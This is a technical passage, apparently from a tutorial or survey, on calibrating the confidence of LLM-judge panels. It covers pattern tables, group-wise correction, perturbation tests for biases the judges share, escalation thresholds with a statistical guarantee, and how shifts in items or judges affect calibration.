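Adding judges hurt mainly when the map was a pattern table. On LLMBar, a table for all seven judges scored 0.211, while a table for a subset chosen on separate validation data scored 0.203. Across the four data sets, the chosen tables used 2.5 to 4.1 judges on average, and the chosen simpler maps used 6.2 to 7. For simple maps, these results agree with Li's advice to keep nearly all the judges, at least for a panel of seven. Adding related judges helps less, because they repeat one another's errors and so add little to the effective number of votes.

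A pattern table can be the better method when the votes interact. In simulated data where the label depended on a combination of six votes that no weighted sum could express, the table's squared error fell from 0.224 to 0.061 once there were enough labels to cover the patterns. None of the four real data sets appeared to have this kind of interaction.

Li says about 30 labels are needed, the point where beta calibration's log loss dropped sharply. If the labels were all 1, this shows only that it took about 30 examples to fit a map that returns 1. For a small panel with a simple map, a few hundred labelled items would be safer, plus a test set of similar size to check the result.

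### Correcting groups of items

A map can also use facts about the item. The judge in the earlier example always states 80%, and its verdicts were right 70% of the time when it chose the longer answer and 90% of the time otherwise. Replacing 80% with 70% in the first case and 90% in the second leaves ECE at zero but raises the resolution from zero to 0.01, because confidence now differs between more and less reliable verdicts.

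*A CaLLM Judge Is a Better Judge* automates this kind of correction for a single judge's stated confidence. A language model (the judge itself, in the main experiments) turns each of the two answers into a list of numbers that represents its content and style. An algorithm called MCGrad uses the stated confidence and the difference between the two lists to search for groups of comparisons where the confidence is too high or too low, and corrects many overlapping groups at once. The developer doesn't have to name the groups, but can add them as extra inputs.

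The experiments used a 30-billion-parameter judge and five sets of comparisons, and fitted and tested the correction on different folds of the data. The correction brought the multicalibration error below the threshold for strong evidence of miscalibration in 12 of 14 combinations of data set and bias. Naming the groups (answer order, length and model family) brought all 14 below it. The correction also raised accuracy by about 4.6 percentage points on average. Recalibrating vote shares rarely raises accuracy, but here the map had new information from the text of the answers.

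Most of the competing methods in the main comparison, such as averaging over both answer orders, use no labels, so they were at a disadvantage. In a fairer comparison, the group correction still did better than ordinary calibration maps, which also learn from labels, in all 14 combinations.

The threshold is harder to exceed with fewer comparisons. On MT-Bench, with 709 comparisons, a remaining error of 13.4% for answer order did not count as strong evidence of miscalibration. On the largest set, with 73,900 comparisons, a remaining error of 5.6% for length was enough to exceed the threshold. Rare groups also provide few examples for learning a correction. The method should also work on a panel's combined probability, but the paper tests only single judges.

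### Altering the inputs to find shared biases

Labels can show that a panel is overconfident, but not which biases its judges share. In *VoirDire*, Shin and Sala (2026) look for these biases by changing features that shouldn't matter, such as formatting, length or the order of the answers. They have the same judges score the original and altered versions, and record how much each judge's score changes.

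If adding headings to a set of answers raises the scores from judges 1 and 2 by two points but does not change judge 3's scores, then part of the agreement between judges 1 and 2 on a neatly formatted answer may come from the formatting. The method shrinks the part of the scores that shifts together under such alterations. It then chooses judge weights that maximise the variance of the combined score across items, divided by the sum of that score's average squared change under the alterations and a small penalty. Judge 3 would get more weight than in a plain average.

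Shin and Sala used panels of 11 or 20 small open models on 12 data sets, with 32 altered items for each type of alteration. Their method reduced average error on scoring tasks by 7.4% and raised accuracy on two-way tasks by 2.2 percentage points, compared with the best existing method on each data set. The largest gain in accuracy was on RewardBench 2, from 60.5% to 65.8%. On CivilComments, a set of online comments, an existing method did slightly better (74.7% against 73.9%).

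Creating the altered items takes no labels, but Shin and Sala used labelled validation data to choose the types of alteration and two settings. They measured error and accuracy, not ECE. The combined score is not a probability, so a developer would still need to fit a map to convert it to one. The method also can't detect a factual misconception that all the judges share, such as a misreading of the same budget figure, unless one of the alterations disturbs it.

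### Thresholds with a guarantee

A developer who wants to accept verdicts automatically may need only a confidence threshold above which at least 90% of verdicts agree with people, rather than a calibrated probability for each verdict. *Trust or Escalate* sets such thresholds with a statistical guarantee.

Its confidence comes from simulated annotators. The prompt contains five decisions by one human annotator, and the judge predicts that annotator's verdict on a new pair. Repeating this with examples from five annotators and averaging the token probabilities gives the verdict and its confidence. With GPT-4-turbo on AlpacaEval, a set of chatbot answers, ECE fell from 0.217 for ordinary token probability to 0.095, and AUROC rose from 0.64 to 0.72. Stated confidence had an ECE of 0.215 and an AUROC of only 0.55.

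Imitating real people explains only part of the improvement. When the examples carried random labels, ECE on AlpacaEval still fell to 0.113 and AUROC rose to 0.71, so most of the gain on that dataset came from varying the prompt. Real labels mattered more on a set of summaries, where AUROC was 0.731 for token probability, 0.734 with random labels and 0.755 with real ones.

The threshold comes from a separate set of labelled pairs. The developer chooses a maximum error rate α and a probability δ with which the guarantee may fail. Starting from a very high threshold and moving down, the procedure counts the accepted verdicts and the errors among them. It then calculates an upper bound, the highest true error rate at which so few errors would still occur with probability δ. It stops before the bound exceeds α. With α and δ both at 10%, the calculation might look like this:

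| Threshold | Accepted | Errors | Observed error rate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 100 | 4 | 4.0% | 7.8% |
| 0.90 | 200 | 12 | 6.0% | 8.8% |
| 0.85 | 260 | 21 | 8.1% | 10.7% |

The procedure picks 0.90. At 0.85 the observed error rate is still below 10%, but the true rate could plausibly be higher.

When a judge's confidence falls below its threshold, the pair goes to a stronger judge, whose own threshold is fitted on the pairs that weaker judges passed up to it. With three judges, each test uses δ/3, so the chance that any of the three guarantees fails is at most δ. People judge any pairs on which no LLM judge is confident enough.

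The experiments used Mistral-7B, then GPT-3.5, then GPT-4-turbo, all now old models, with 500 labelled pairs for setting the thresholds. On the summaries, with a target of 90% agreement, the results over 1,000 random splits were:

| Rule | Verdicts accepted | Splits that met the target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, threshold of 0.90 taken at face value | 89.6% | 42.0% |
| GPT-4, threshold from the observed error rate | 57.7% | 47.5% |
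| Three judges, threshold from the upper bound | 55.7% | 90.8% |

The upper bound reduced coverage only slightly and roughly doubled the chance of meeting the target. On chatbot answers with a target of 85%, the three judges accepted 63.2% of the pairs and met the target in 91.0% of the splits. GPT-4 alone, accepting every pair, agreed with people about 78% of the time.

Escalation doesn't always save money. With five simulated annotators per judge, the chatbot experiment cost 2.8 times as much as asking GPT-4 once about every pair. With one simulated annotator, it cost 0.66 times as much and accepted only slightly fewer pairs (60.9%).

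The guarantee covers the accepted verdicts as a whole, so agreement could still be much lower for one kind of question than for another.

### When the items or the judges change

Every method in this section assumes that new items resemble the labelled ones. Suppose the panel in the first example starts checking legal documents, and its unanimous verdicts on them are right 70% of the time. The map still returns 0.91 for those verdicts, and the votes alone may not show that this is too high.

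*Trust or Escalate* tests one such change. The thresholds came from comparisons between one group of chatbots, and the test pairs came from chatbots outside that group. More than 90% of runs still met the target, although coverage at the 85% target fell from 63.2% to 55.4%. This is encouraging for a developer who needs to evaluate a new model, but the change is fairly mild because the users' questions and the source of the human labels stayed the same.

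A change in difficulty is harder to handle. When Li fitted maps on hard pairs and applied them to easy ones, log loss fell from 4.92 to 0.075. With maps fitted on easy pairs and applied to hard ones, it fell only from 3.49 to 0.49, and methods that adjust for difficulty did not close the gap. The doubt about Li's labels applies to these figures too, but Li's explanation, that the same score can go with different accuracies on easy and hard items, is sound. The fitting set should therefore cover the full range of difficulty.

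Replacing a judge also invalidates the map, and changing the prompt's wording can too. When Zhu and colleagues asked four judges for a bare letter instead of a JSON object, about a third of the individual verdicts changed. Refitting the map for the new prompt kept the panel about as useful as before, with a Brier score at most 0.008 worse, but the old map had been fitted to verdicts the judges no longer gave. A provider can cause the same problem by updating a model without changing its name.

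A developer can watch for some changes without labels, for instance by tracking how often the panel is unanimous. That won't reveal a drop in accuracy if the judges agree as often as before, so the developer also needs some fresh labels. If the accuracy of unanimous verdicts has fallen from 91% to 80%, labelling a random sample of 100 of them will usually reveal the drop.
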